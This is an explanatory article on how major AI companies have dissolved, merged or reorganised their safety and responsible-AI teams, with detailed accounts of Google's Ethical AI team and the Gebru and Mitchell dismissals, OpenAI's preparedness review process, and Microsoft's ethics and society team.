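# Dissolution and restructuring of safety and responsible-AI teams at major AI companies

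## What these teams do, and the ways they come to an end

Most large AI companies employ people whose main job is to study, test for or limit the harm the company's systems might do. Responsible AI usually refers to work on the current harms of AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy and misleading output. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their developers and users intend. Preparedness, a term from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, means testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, for example through a biological or cyber attack, and planning safeguards. Since 2020 Google, Microsoft, Meta, Twitter and OpenAI have each broken up, merged or moved at least one team that did such work. Critics have tended to call these changes a retreat from safety, while the companies have tended to describe them as a better way of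 organising the same work.

### Four kinds of work

Some teams help product groups with design. At Microsoft, the ethics and society team, a mix of engineers, designers and philosophers, did this work. According to Platformer's March 2023 article *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team devised a role-playing game called Judgment Call, in which, during development, designers imagined and discussed the harms a product might cause. One former member recalled that product staff did not know how to apply the company's general AI principles, and that the team's job was to show them. Product groups can ignore such advice. The team proposed that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, refuse prompts naming living artists. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool without that block, while Microsoft says it modified the tool before launch to address the team's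 concerns.

Other staff publish research on harms, sometimes about technology their own employer sells. The best-known example is a 2020 paper by Timnit Gebru, then a researcher at Google, which Platformer describes as critical of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A Google spokesman quoted in BloombergQuint's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* cited hundreds of staff working on responsible AI and more than 200 publications in a year. A paper cannot formally block a launch either. It matters only if people with power over the product, or outsiders who can embarrass the company, read it and act.

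A launch review is an internal check that a product must pass, or is advised to pass, before release. Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN) checked internal projects against the company's published AI principles. It did more than 500 reviews in 2023, including one of the Bard chatbot, according to Wired's January 2024 report *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. According to Microsoft's filing under the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a disclosure scheme for AI developers, staff must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI of any "sensitive use" and then go through extra steps. A sensitive use is one that could seriously affect someone's life opportunities, physical safety or human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative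 AI products and features.

Frontier testing is the newest of the four. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time. Testers try to find out whether it has abilities that could contribute to mass harm. OpenAI described an example in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In early August 2026, its staff tested an unreleased model called Astra and concluded they could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company then paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements.

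### Who can stop a release

Of these four, only launch review and frontier testing can block a release, and even there the reviewers seldom make the final decision. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, from 2023, describes Microsoft's sensitive-use reviews and reports the company's claim that it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications. But the number of reviews doesn't show how many projects were refused, because a review can also end in a changed product or a narrower launch.

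OpenAI has described its procedure in more detail than most. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do if a model has them. Under the April 2025 version, every model covered by the framework goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. A model that crosses the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before deployment. One that crosses the "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, and for cyber abilities the company must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be. The panel then assesses the planned safeguards and recommends release, more evidence or stronger protection.

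The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. That person can accept the remaining risk and act without the panel, which, in OpenAI's word, cannot "filibuster". A board committee may review the decision, and the board may reverse it. The testers supply evidence to the panel and the panel advises the executive, so the strength of the check depends a good deal on how that executive treats the advice.

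The tests changed the outcome for Astra. OpenAI delayed the model, then released it in September as GPT-6 Astra and restricted its most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). By then OpenAI had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, so the 2025 procedure shows how the company made such decisions up to that summer but may not describe its later practice.

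### How a team ends

The simplest way for a team to end is a layoff. In March 2023, Microsoft told the last members of its ethics and society team on a video call that it was eliminating the team. The team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had already left it with about seven. Platformer reported that most of the members had moved to other jobs inside Microsoft.

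A team can also end through reassignment, without anyone losing a job. In February 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had reassigned the members of its Mission Alignment team, whose stated focus was safe and trustworthy AI systems. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that the team's leader became the company's "chief futurist".

In a merger, a company puts several teams under one leader, and the smaller teams may continue within the larger one. Google brought its responsible-AI teams together under a single executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). In July 2026, OpenAI combined safety and research under a new vice president as its head of safety left (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*).

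A transfer moves an intact team, or most of it, to another part of the company. Google moved 90% of RESIN to its trust and safety staff in early 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. This is an imperfect example, because RESIN's founder, Jen Gennai, had left her role that same month.

Sometimes a team ends after its leader leaves. The standard example is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Its leader, Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and the company wound the team down, according to a short history of such closures by the German IT firm Fame Systems. A company can appoint a successor when a leader resigns, so ending the team is still partly a management decision, even when the resignation looks like the cause.

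### "Disbanded" or "reorganised"

These distinctions explain why two honest people can describe the same event in opposite terms. Reporters usually ask what happened to the unit, while company spokespeople usually answer about the people and the tasks. When Microsoft cut ethics and society to seven people in October 2022, John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, told the staff that the team was not going away. "It's evolving," he said, with more of the effort moving into individual product teams. Google said RESIN's work would continue in a stronger form, but gave no details. Such statements may be accurate about where the work went and still omit that nobody is now in charge of all of it.

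A team has been dissolved if it no longer exists as a unit with its own leader, staff and remit, whether its members lost their jobs or moved to new ones. This test is enough to classify most cases. Microsoft's team was much reduced in October 2022 but survived until March 2023. Mission Alignment ended in February 2026, although its members stayed at OpenAI. Google's 2021 merger was not in itself a dissolution, since a team can keep its leader and remit under a new executive. RESIN is harder to classify because most of its staff moved together, so it depends on whether they kept a leader and remit of their own.

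The test only measures whether a team exists, and a team can exist with a quarter of its former staff and little influence. It also doesn't settle whether the work got better or worse. That is a separate argument between those who favour a dedicated team and those who prefer embedded staff, meaning safety or responsibility specialists who work inside the groups that build the products.

### What a reporting line controls

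The managers above a team, known as its reporting line, set its budget and priorities and are the first to hear its objections. At an AI company, the budget includes compute, the processor time needed to train and study models. At the October 2022 meeting, one member of ethics and society asked Montgomery, one of the managers above the team, to reconsider, citing the harm the company's products had done. He refused, saying that the pressures on him had not changed. He had already told the staff that the chief executive and the chief technology officer, whom he answered to, wanted to get new models to customers very fast.

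Staff know how much it matters who they report to. After Google dismissed Gebru, her colleagues on the Ethical AI team wrote a six-page letter saying they had lost confidence in Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and asking the company to remove her from their "reporting chain". The Verge noted in February 2021 that the reorganisation under Croak would do this.

At least one commentator had the opposite reaction to OpenAI's merger of July 2026. The newsletter essay *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* objects to the new reporting chain, in which safety teams report to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. In his memo announcing the change, Chen wrote that the company was training models much faster and that release cycles had become much shorter. Under this chain, an objection that would slow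 a model down goes to executives who are also responsible for producing it. It is hard to tell from an organisation chart whether that weakens the objection or gets it to someone able to act on it.

### The evidence and its biases

Nearly everything known about these episodes comes from people with a stake in them. Leaked recordings and emails are the strongest evidence, because they preserve what managers told staff without expecting the public to hear it. The best example is Platformer's audio of the Microsoft meeting, though whoever leaked it most likely chose that meeting because it went badly.

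Resignation statements come from people with direct knowledge and often a grievance. When Leike left OpenAI, he wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His statement is valuable evidence of how the head of a team saw his position, but colleagues who were content had no reason to publish anything. The silence of other former employees is no more reliable as evidence. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been making departing staff promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned.

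Much of the remaining information comes from anonymous staff. Wired relied on four anonymous people for its RESIN story, so readers cannot judge how senior they were or what they stood to lose. Such sources may become scarcer. In October 2026 OpenAI defended firing three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three argued that safety staff would now be afraid to raise concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026).

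Company posts are reliable on dates, names and new reporting lines, but much less reliable on motives. In an April 2024 memo, *Building for our AI future*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced changes to responsible AI alongside changes to models and devices, and presented them all as ways to simplify decisions and speed up work. That may well have been his aim, but such a memo would read much the same if the company also wanted to spend less on responsible AI.

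The number of articles about an event is a poor measure of how well established it is, because they may all repeat the same source. OODA Loop's brief on RESIN is an extract from the Wired story and adds no other source. *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) relied on Platformer for the end of Mission Alignment. Ropek's article is stronger evidence because he got OpenAI to confirm the reassignments. In August 2026, other outlets likewise repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) now carries OpenAI's denial and an admission that the outlet should have sought comment before publishing.

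Journalists also report more on teams that close than on teams that continue. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI was operating when the company closed its ethics and society team, and it still is, but a year of routine reviews gives them little to write about. Any list of cases drawn from the news will therefore make break-ups look more typical than they are. It will also miss some declines, because companies don't announce that a team is shrinking when managers leave vacancies open. The dated list below has both problems. A dash in the list means the headcount is missing.

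| Date | Company | Team | Reported size | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Google | Responsible-AI teams, including Ethical AI | Hundreds working on responsible AI, by Google's count | Merged them under Marian Croak |
| September 2022 | Meta | Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Dissolved it |
| October 2022 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 after the cut | Reassigned most members |
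| November 2022 | Twitter | Machine-learning ethics team | — | Laid off nearly all members |
| March 2023 | Microsoft | Ethics and society | About 7 | Laid off the remaining members |
| November 2023 | Meta | Responsible AI | — | Reassigned most members to generative AI |
| January 2024 | Google | Responsible Innovation (RESIN) | "Small" | Moved 90% of it to trust and safety |
| April 2024 | Google | Responsible-AI teams in Google Research | — | Transferred them to Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory |
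| May 2024 | OpenAI | Superalignment | — | Dissolved it after its leader resigned |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | AGI Readiness, on preparing for AI of human-level ability | — | Dissolved it as its leader left |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | Mission Alignment | — | Reassigned its members |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Safety teams | — | Merged them with research under Mia Glaese |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Preparedness | — | Divided its work by subject; denies having disbanded it |

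## Google's Ethical AI team, 2018 to 2022

Google's February 2021 merger came eleven weeks after the company parted with one leader of its Ethical AI team and a day before it fired the other. The team had about a dozen members and belonged to Google Brain, then the company's most prominent AI lab. It studied the social harms of AI, including AI that Google sold. The conflict that led to both leaders' departures became a crisis over one research paper.

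### A small team with a wide remit

Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, traces the team to late 2017, when Margaret Mitchell formed a small group for "ethical AI research". Mitchell, an expert in software that describes images in words, had joined Google from Microsoft the year before. She recruited Timnit Gebru, who arrived as co-leader in September 2018. Gebru was already known for Gender Shades, a study in which she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT found that commercial systems for detecting the gender of a face were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. One was from Microsoft, where Gebru worked at the time, and Microsoft's research lab promoted a newspaper article about the study on its homepage.

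The Ethical AI team's two leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran Brain researcher. His superiors were Megan Kacholia, a vice president, and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Google had several other teams working on responsible AI, but according to Simonite they were more closely tied to the company's business priorities. Ethical AI had more freedom to choose its questions, and its leaders persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists.

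The team mainly did research, but Mitchell also wanted to change products. She depended on goodwill to do this because managers did not regularly assign engineers to such work, and she sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself. When the team noticed that Gmail's Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer, one member raised this privately with an engineer on the project. The Gmail team eventually stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. Ethical AI also helped persuade Google to give up some revenue from face recognition. Microsoft and Amazon were selling the technology for almost any purpose, including police work, while Google launched a service that recognised only public figures and offered it only to media customers it had vetted.

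The team's most lasting product was the model card, a short document stating what a model is for, how well it performs under different conditions and where it is likely to fail. Mitchell, Gebru and seven collaborators introduced it in January 2019. It built on Gebru's earlier proposal that engineers document their training data, as makers of electronic components do with data sheets for their parts. Mitchell's team chose a deliberately bland name and promoted the idea within the company, where it suited a culture that rewarded people for launching tools. Google's cloud division adopted the cards to show customers, for instance, how its face-detection software performed on different kinds of images, though a model card doesn't oblige anyone to fix the weaknesses it discloses.

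Relations with management were strained well before the paper, so the paper alone may not fully explain what happened after it. Two months after she arrived, Gebru joined the worldwide staff walkout over Google's treatment of women. Mitchell told Dean that unfair performance reviews had held back her pay and promotion. In 2019 she, Gebru and two colleagues circulated a document on the treatment of women in Google's research teams. Some colleagues found Gebru hard to work with. One researcher, speaking anonymously, told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and cited a heated argument about racism on a mailing list in summer 2020. Gebru doesn't deny that the argument was heated but says it did some good.

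### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In September 2020 Gebru and Mitchell learned that 40 Google employees had met to discuss the future of large language models. Two of the other responsible-AI teams had attended, but nobody had invited theirs. That month, Gebru wrote to Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and they agreed to write a paper on the risks of such models. Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, lists seven authors: herself and Angelina McMillan-Major from her university, and Gebru, Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson from Google.

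In the version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* published in March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether developers had thought enough about the risks of ever larger models before building them. They reviewed existing research and ran no new experiments.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" first discussed the energy used to train language models. It cited a study estimating that one training run had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person accounts for about 5 tonnes a year. That run included an automated search through many possible designs, which takes an unusually large amount of computing. The study's estimate for a single training run of BERT, Google's own language model, was more than 400 times smaller, roughly one passenger's share of a flight across the United States. The paper's moral objection was that climate change falls hardest on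 people, such as residents of the Maldives, whose languages the big models barely serve.

The longest argument in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was about training data. Developers take most of it from the web, where the people who write are not a representative sample of humanity. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, an early model, from pages linked on Reddit, and surveys had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make this worse. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, most of them sexual, and probably lost much writing by gay and transgender people as a result. Bender and colleagues also warned of "documentation debt", which arises when a developer collects a dataset without recording its contents and it is then too large to document afterwards. They proposed that developers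 budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can describe.

They also thought the field was misdirecting its effort. About 26% of the papers they sampled from leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of this work measured how well such models did on tests of language understanding, which earlier studies had shown the models could pass by exploiting superficial cues. The paper's title comes from their related claim that a language model strings words together according to how often they go together, without reference to meaning, and that readers supply the meaning themselves. Fluent text can therefore mislead people. Extremists might use a model to fill a recruitment forum with imaginary supporters. Israeli police had already arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

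Few specialists found the paper shocking at the time. An academic who read the submitted draft called it "middle of the road". Kahn (2020), in *Google's ouster of a top A.I. researcher may have come down to this*, pointed out that OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, had discussed some of the same problems of bias and energy use. He also wrote that Google might have minded the paper more than its content seemed to warrant because BERT, Google's language model, was already part of its search engine and ran best on specialised chips that outside companies could get only by renting them from Google.

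### The order to retract

Google's managers knew about the paper early. In October 2020 Dean wrote in Gebru's annual review that she should help make the company's language software consistent with its AI principles. She told him about the draft, and he replied that he would learn from reading it. She also told the communications department and Marian Croak, an engineering executive on an internal review panel, who asked for a copy.

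Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval a day later, according to Vice. Google staff dated the approval to September in a letter reported by VentureBeat (2020). They wrote that Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper, and that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed it. Whichever month is right, someone at Google approved the paper before it went to the conference. Dean has never disputed this, and his email mentions the approval.

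In November Kacholia summoned Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to withdraw the paper, or take the Google authors' names off it, by the day after Thanksgiving. As Gebru recalls it, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. Kacholia then gave Bengio a written list of criticisms of the paper, with instructions to read it to Gebru but not send it. According to Gebru and her notes from the time, the list contained no specific edits. It criticized the paper for treating some subjects "casually" and painting too bleak a picture, and asserted that Google had designed all its uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Google later explained the secrecy by saying managers feared Gebru would pass the criticism around the company.

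Gebru replied with six pages, asking how she could revise the paper. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia wrote asking for confirmation that either Google's name would come off the paper or the authors would withdraw it. Gebru sent two emails the next day.

In the first, to Kacholia, she offered to remove her own name from the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review process for later research. If Google refused, she said she would leave after taking time to make sure her team was stable.

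The second email went to a mailing list for women at Google Brain and their allies. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces it in full. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody in charge was accountable for acting on them. She wrote that women made up about 14% of the organisation's hires that year, against 39% of Bengio's, and that he had nothing to gain from doing better. She described the order to retract her paper as a way of silencing people like her, and recommended seeking outside pressure on the company, such as from the Congressional Black Caucus.

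On the evening of Wednesday 2 December, a member of Gebru's team messaged her to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia rejecting the conditions and ending her employment immediately. Kacholia said Gebru could not stay on because parts of the second email were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

### Resigned or fired

Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff the following morning. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying, including being told the identity of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and had said she would otherwise leave and "work on an end date". Google, he wrote, accepted her decision to resign. Gebru says that Google fired her.

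Gebru and Google agree on most of the facts. Both say that she offered to leave at a later date if Google refused her terms, and that Google refused and ended her employment at once. Vice reported that California law treats workers as fired if they give notice for a future date and their employer then dismisses them immediately. Gebru's case was slightly different because she had offered to agree on a date and hadn't named one. Still, she had not submitted a resignation, Bengio knew of none, and Google chose the day she left. "Fired" is the more accurate word, though Google still maintained in June 2021 that she had resigned.

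Google gave different reasons for ending Gebru's employment and for blocking the paper. Kacholia cited Gebru's email to colleagues as the reason for ending her employment, and a company could reasonably object to a manager telling hundreds of staff to give up on its diversity programmes. Dean said Google had received the paper only a day before the deadline, when it required two weeks for review, and that the paper left out too much relevant research.

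The dates support Dean's claim of short notice, but it is doubtful that Google normally enforced a two-week rule. According to Vice, the employees who wrote the staff letter had collected data on internal reviews and found that most approvals came right before the deadline, and 41% came after it. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, objected to the other half of Dean's argument. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes him as writing that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review".

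This evidence is limited because the letter came from people campaigning on Gebru's behalf, and Le Roux was describing only his own papers. But even if Google did enforce the rule strictly, a late submission would explain withholding approval in October, not ordering a retraction in late November, after Google had approved the paper and the authors had sent it to the conference.

Dean's complaint about missing research was at best partly fair. He said the paper overlooked newer work on making large models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found 128 references, including some to work on shrinking models and measuring their bias. The draft mentioned such work and argued that it was not enough. Particular papers may well have been missing, and Bender said she was open to adding references. Authors ordinarily respond to such a complaint by revising,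 which Gebru had asked to do. The conference's own reviewers later accepted the paper.

Nobody outside Google has established who decided to block the paper, or why. One employee familiar with research reviews told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that responsible-AI teams with better links to the product groups felt Ethical AI was intruding on their work. Dean's objections are too minor to explain an order to retract, so a commercial or territorial motive seems likely. Two years of bad relations probably did more than either motive to speed up the dismissal.

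The published paper lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Mitchell. According to a note at the end, some authors' employer had required them to remove their names.

### The "sensitive topics" review

Three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters reported that Google had tightened its control over research earlier in the year. The report also ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). Under a policy that three employees dated to June 2020, researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before starting work on certain subjects, including face analysis and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. A longer list of sensitive topics had dozens of entries, including China, the oil industry, religion, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services.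 Eight current and former employees said these checks were in addition to the standard review for problems such as leaked trade secrets, which fits what Le Roux had said.

Reuters found at least three papers in which Google had asked researchers not to show its technology in a bad light. The clearest case was a paper on software that recommends videos and other content. In a draft, the researchers raised concerns that this software could spread disinformation and contribute to political polarisation. A senior manager told them to "take great care to strike a positive tone". In the published version, they wrote that such systems can promote accurate information, and they removed every reference to Google's products, including YouTube. In a second paper, researchers softened a passage about mistakes by Google Translate. In a third, researchers had shown that language models can reproduce personal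 data and copyrighted text from their training material, and after review they removed a discussion of the legal risks.

A company has sound reasons to have lawyers read a paper about copyright before publication. Google's handling of the recommendation paper is harder to defend, because the reviewers' request changed what readers would learn about the technology, and the published version doesn't disclose the change. The case also weakens Google's defence that its staff published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in a year, since readers can't tell from that total how many of them Google had staff tone down.

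Reuters could not find out whether "Stochastic Parrots" had gone through this review. Mitchell, still at Google when the report appeared, said that blocking papers on grounds other than good peer review would amount to "a serious problem of censorship". Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, made a similar complaint in a long internal email about company lawyers' changes to a language-model paper, comparing the episode to "Big Brother stepping in". That paper was quite possibly the third of those Reuters described.

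In February 2021 research executives promised changes to research oversight. According to a Reuters report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt*, they were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risk and expected most papers to need no extra vetting. But Dean also told researchers to expect firmer guidance on the company's research goals. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. The Ethical AI team studied the harm done by Google's products, so its work could easily come under more control than before.

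### Mitchell's dismissal and the merger under Croak

By 9 December, more than 2,200 Google employees and about 3,100 people outside the company had signed a protest letter. That day Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised to look into how Gebru had left. He wrote that Google should accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman "left Google unhappily". According to Columbia Journalism Review, Gebru replied that he had apologised for the outcome but not for what the company did to her.

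Mitchell continued to lead the team for several weeks and publicly criticised Google. She believed discrimination had played a part in Gebru's removal. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to search her work email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google suspended her, saying she had set off an internal security system. It fired her on 19 February. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, and of taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

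These two accounts can both be true. A script that copies years of correspondence may well break a security policy, whatever its purpose. The public evidence doesn't show what the files contained or whether Google would have dismissed someone else for doing the same. Mitchell saw her dismissal as a continuation of Gebru's. In a tweet quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021), she wrote that the team was "being increasingly punished" for the trauma of the first firing.

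Google had announced the merger the day before it fired Mitchell. Croak, who had asked for a copy of the paper the previous autumn, took charge of Ethical AI and of other groups working on fairness in machine learning, computer vision and language software, as well as engineers who built fairness tools. Grant and Bass reported that Croak had already chaired a meeting of Dean and Kacholia with researchers and the company's network of Black employees. In the video announcing her appointment, she said the field was full of conflict and that she wanted people to discuss their differences more diplomatically.

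The merger removed Kacholia from the reporting line, as the staff had asked, but Dean remained because Croak reported to him. Dean had written in December that he and Kacholia had made the final decision on the paper together. A researcher with another unwelcome paper would therefore have a new manager but still work under one of the two people who blocked the last one.

Bengio, whom both leaders had come to see as an ally, resigned after 14 years at Google. The team had now lost both its leaders and their manager in about five months. Apple had hired Bengio by early May 2021, according to a Reuters item on NDTV's *Margaret Mitchell* page. David Baker, a director with 16 years at Google, also quit over the company's treatment of Gebru.

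Simonite's word "decapitated" describes what happened better than "dissolved" does. Google removed Ethical AI's leaders and placed the remaining researchers in a larger organisation, but it did not abolish the team or lay off its members. A year later, the team still had members there under its own name.

### The promise to double the staff

In May 2021 Croak announced at a Wall Street Journal event that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding over the coming years. She gave no date or budget. *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (Tech Brew, 2022) reported that Google, when asked how many people it had added, declined to provide any numbers or a timetable. Croak said only that the teams were still growing.

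Alex Hanna, a former senior research scientist on Ethical AI, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Hanna had left in February 2022, nine months after the announcement, and may not have seen hiring elsewhere in a large organisation. The promise was hard to break because it had no deadline, and Google's inconsistent staff counts made it difficult to verify. A target of 200 implies about 100 people at the start, but a few months earlier the company had cited "hundreds" working on responsible AI, presumably including people in product and policy groups. Google could have settled the matter by publishing one figure from each year. Its refusal doesn't prove that Croak's organisation failed to grow, but it is a reason not to count the promise as kept.

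Former members were at least as concerned about the team's power as about its size. Croak's organisation was part of Google's research division, separate from Search, Ads and YouTube. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, told Tech Brew that those product groups had no obligation to get an ethics review from his colleagues. His team had to persuade them that ethics would make a product better, and if it failed, the product went ahead anyway. He said some teams did ask for reviews, including those at YouTube and Safe Search, which heard from customers when something went wrong. Lemoine said Google had just put him on leave, but he still thought the company was "heading in the right direction" on AI ethics.

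He was speaking only about the research organisation. Google had other checks, including the review panel on which Croak had sat. But the merger had evidently not given the ethics researchers any more authority over products than Mitchell had when she was writing safeguards for other teams. Dylan Baker, a software engineer who left Ethical AI in the same month as Hanna, thought the company now preferred that the research not lead to changes in products. Hanna called the approval process for papers arduous and arbitrary, and said the result depended heavily on the reviewer. Google would not tell Tech Brew whether it had made the changes to that process that it had promised in 2021.

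Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, said the merger had put five or six teams under one set of leaders, which made it easier to agree on goals and gave the work more visibility at the top of the company. Her example was model cards, which her colleagues were trying to produce more automatically across Google. A central organisation could plausibly help with this by making an idea that Mitchell once had to take from team to team part of the company's standard tools. But product groups had already accepted model cards. Critical research of the kind that led to the dispute is a harder test of the merger, and Hanna's experience is better evidence on that point.

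### What spread outside Google

Model cards, a format that Gebru and Mitchell helped invent, had spread beyond Google before the team lost its leaders. Google's rival OpenAI published one for GPT-3, acknowledging that text from the internet over-represents younger people and those in richer countries. "Stochastic Parrots," by Bender and colleagues, makes the same point and cites the card in a footnote.

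Google lost support over the dismissals among academics who had worked with it. The organisers of the conference that accepted the paper dropped the company as a sponsor. Luke Stark, who studies the social effects of AI at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 Google grant. He had applied for it in December 2020, when he still considered Ethical AI a strong example of what corporate researchers could do. Nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai to question his commitment to preventing harm from AI. When Mitchell was trying to save the paper, she had told executives that publishing it would support the argument that Google could police itself.

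Gebru concluded that research of this kind needed money from outside the industry. She founded the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR) with more than $3.7 million in funding, according to AIWI's *Timnit Gebru*. Hanna and Dylan Baker joined her when they left Google in February 2022. No company can order DAIR to withdraw a paper, but its researchers can't speak privately with the engineer who runs Smart Reply. Few institutions outside the large companies can afford the data and computing power to study the biggest models.

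## Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2020 to 2026

Microsoft's ethics and society team existed mainly to help product groups, whereas Google's ethics researchers had to persuade product groups to accept their help. The team worked with designers and engineers who were still deciding what a product should do. Microsoft closed the team in March 2023, while adding OpenAI's models to products across the company.

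### Turning principles into products

Microsoft has six principles for AI: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency and accountability. The principles don't specify how a search box or a photo tool should work, so the ethics and society team worked that out with product teams. In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader described ethics as a design problem that traditional design schools did not teach.

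The team's card game, Judgment Call, is the simplest example of its method. UXP2's *Judgment Call The Game*, a guide for designers, describes how players choose a real or invented product and list the people it would affect directly, affect indirectly or exclude. They then draw cards that assign them a rating, a person and one of the principles, and review the product as that person. Someone working on a hiring tool might have to write a one-star review about fairness from the perspective of a rejected applicant. The team's leader thought that people naturally avoid conflict and that a game would make awkward conversations easier to start.

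The leader also warned that Judgment Call could not replace proper research with users, since players can only imagine what other people would say. The team published two other exercises alongside it. In Harms Modeling, a product team lists the ways its technology could hurt people, much as security engineers list possible attacks, and rates each for severity, scale, probability and frequency. In Community Jury, people whom the product would affect question the product team for at least an hour and a half, with a neutral moderator, and help work out solutions.

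The World Economic Forum's *4 lessons on designing responsible, ethical tech* (2021), a case study of Microsoft, credited such tools with making it easier for product teams to empathise with people the industry often overlooks. It also recommended that companies judge their employees' performance against their ethical principles. A game like Judgment Call can't do that, and a designer who played it could still return to a manager who cared only about the launch date.

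### The office that writes the rules

The Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft set up in 2019, has a wider job. Microsoft says the Office sets company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive cases and works on public policy. Microsoft (2021) acknowledged that some of the 12 groups that tried the first version of the rules, called the Responsible AI Standard, had struggled with its open-ended questions and wanted more concrete requirements. This supports the former ethics and society employee who told Platformer that product staff did not know how to apply the principles. The Office wrote a more specific second version, which Microsoft published in 2022.

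The Office's case reviews show its influence most clearly. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a law enforcement agency that wanted face recognition for three purposes: identifying drivers at traffic stops, checking people into prison and confirming prisoners' identities as they moved around. An employee reported the request. A "champ", an employee appointed to promote the rules in one part of the company, investigated it with the Office and passed it to a working group of Aether, an internal committee of scientific and engineering experts. The working group declined to support using the technology at traffic stops because it was not reliable enough in uncontrolled settings, where a mistake could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the agency dropped that idea. Microsoft agreed to build a trial version for the prison, provided that people kept control of the system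 and the agency trained its staff.

Reviewers in a case like this decide whether Microsoft should take on a project and on what conditions. Ethics and society spent more of its time on products the company had already decided to build, and it seems to have had no formal place in the process. When Natasha Crampton, who heads the Office, described the central responsible-AI groups in January 2021, she named the Office, Aether and an engineering group that builds tools, but not ethics and society. The team's advice therefore depended on product managers who wanted it, as Margaret Mitchell's had at Google. The team was also easier to close because no required step depended on it.

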